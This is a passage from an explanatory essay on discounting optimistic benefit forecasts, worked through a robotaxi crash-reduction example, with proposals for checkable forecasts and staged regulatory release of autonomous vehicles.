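> best estimate: 1/3 × 80% + 2/3 × 50% = 60%
>
> range, using 30% and 70% for the other fleets: 47% to 73%

The company has no record of adoption on this scale, so that term needs a reference class. Nine earlier services launched without a mandate and reached between 2 and 80 percent of their forecast share, with a middle value of 20 percent:

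> best estimate: 10% × 0.20 = 2% of driving
>
> range: 0.2% to 8% of driving

Putting the two together gives:

> best estimate: 1,000 × 0.60 × 0.02 = 12 crashes prevented a year
>
> low: 1,000 × 0.47 × 0.002 = 1
>
> high: 1,000 × 0.73 × 0.08 = 58

The forecast of 80 becomes about 12, with a range from 1 to 58. Almost all of that range comes from adoption, whose high value is 40 times its low one, compared with about 1.6 times for the effect. Rebound would lower the estimate further. If the robotaxis drive 1.5 miles for every mile they replace, the 60 percent cut becomes 40 percent (1 − 1.5 × 0.40), and the best estimate falls to 8.

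How much the discount matters depends on the decision. A regulator deciding whether to issue a permit should care mainly about the effect per use, because a service that few people use can do little harm as well as little good. The corrected effect is still well above zero, so the permit looks reasonable. A city that may cancel safer junctions because it expects robotaxis to soon prevent the crashes should plan for a figure nearer to 1 than 80.

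### Where these corrections can go wrong

Both methods need more comparable cases than anyone has for autonomous systems. If a new service is comparable to nine past ones, there is an 80 percent chance that its result will fall between the best and the worst of theirs. With only three past services, the chance is 50 percent. Jang estimates that it would take about twelve cities to tell whether a more refined measure of similarity between cities improves the predictions, but the study had four.

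The seventeen forecasts in the table are not independent tests. Fagnant and Kockelman's date came from Brin's forecast, and the outcomes of several others depended on the same slow progress in driverless cars. The forecasts are also famous cases, so the six misses out of seventeen can't be used to estimate how often such forecasts fail.

Selection can also make honest forecasters look biased. Suppose ten projects would each bring benefits of £100 million, and unbiased estimates for them range from £80 million to £120 million. A government that picks the project with the highest estimate will get £20 million less than forecast, although nobody exaggerated. Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge this problem in their data. The discount is still right for projects chosen for their high forecasts, but it would be too large for the full set of estimates.

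It is harder to decide how far to discount forecasts for fast-improving systems, because past errors go out of date, as they did for AI coding tools between 2025 and 2026. One remedy is to give old results less weight. For example, if a result lost half its weight every six months (an invented rate), the 246 tasks in METR's first trial would count as about 31 after a year and a half. The estimate would then depend mostly on newer evidence, or have a very wide range if there was none. This remedy suits coding tools better than adoption forecasts, because a better model doesn't make a hospital or a city change its rules any faster.

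Too much doubt also does harm. In Flyvbjerg and Bester's data, the German light-rail line from Karlsruhe to Bretten had benefits 2.58 times the forecast. A planner who had applied the average for rail would have expected 0.66 times the forecast and been wrong by a factor of almost four. In the robotaxi example, a regulator who required a 75 percent cut in crashes would turn the company away after the correction to 60 percent, and people would keep having crashes that the cars would probably have prevented. A discount should make an estimate more accurate, and a regulator who also wants a margin of safety should add it separately and say how large it is.

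### Making forecasts checkable

Much of this guesswork would be unnecessary if forecasters made claims that others could check. In March 2019, for example, the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open asked how many fatal accidents would happen in the United States by the end of that year while a car was driving itself. The site fixed the dates, defined the vehicles and listed the possible answers. The 325 forecasters gave a 94 percent chance to zero, which was correct. One right answer doesn't show that they were well calibrated, but their forecast could be checked without arguing about what it meant.

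A benefit forecast could be almost as clear. It would include the baseline, the effect per use and the adoption expected each year, with a range for the last two. Any condition, such as a new law, should have its own expected date. Then a forecast like AUVSI's could at least be checked against the date the drone rules arrived, instead of becoming impossible to score.

The data should come from someone other than the forecaster, or be open to outsiders. For robotaxis, that means the monthly mileage by location that IIHS has asked for. Flyvbjerg and Bester want independent audits, rewards for accurate forecasters and penalties for bad ones. Australian courts decided the first cases against traffic forecasters in 2015, one of them over a Sydney toll tunnel that went bankrupt after drawing less than half the predicted traffic. Penalties could backfire, though, if they encouraged forecasters to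 switch to "up to" claims. It would be safer to require a dated forecast first and then punish only gross neglect or deception.

Staged release lets a regulator act before the forecast is certain. A company might start with 50 cars and expand only if they met a target for positive risk balance set in advance. If each car drove 40,000 miles a year, two years would be enough for a useful test:

> 50 cars × 40,000 miles × 2 years = 4 million miles
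>
> injury crashes expected of human drivers, at Waymo's baseline rate: about 15
>
> with an 80 percent reduction: about 3

With three crashes, the plausible range runs up to about nine, well below 15. Human drivers would cause only about 0.04 deaths over the same distance, so a target for deaths would be pointless at this stage.

Exemptions could similarly lapse after a few years unless the promised benefit appeared. Nuro would then have had to show that its exempted delivery vehicle cut emissions by replacing car trips, or make a different case for renewal. Renewal should depend on the effect per use, not on whether the company met its sales forecast. Otherwise a safe service could lose its exemption for growing slowly, and companies would have a reason to expand before they were ready.
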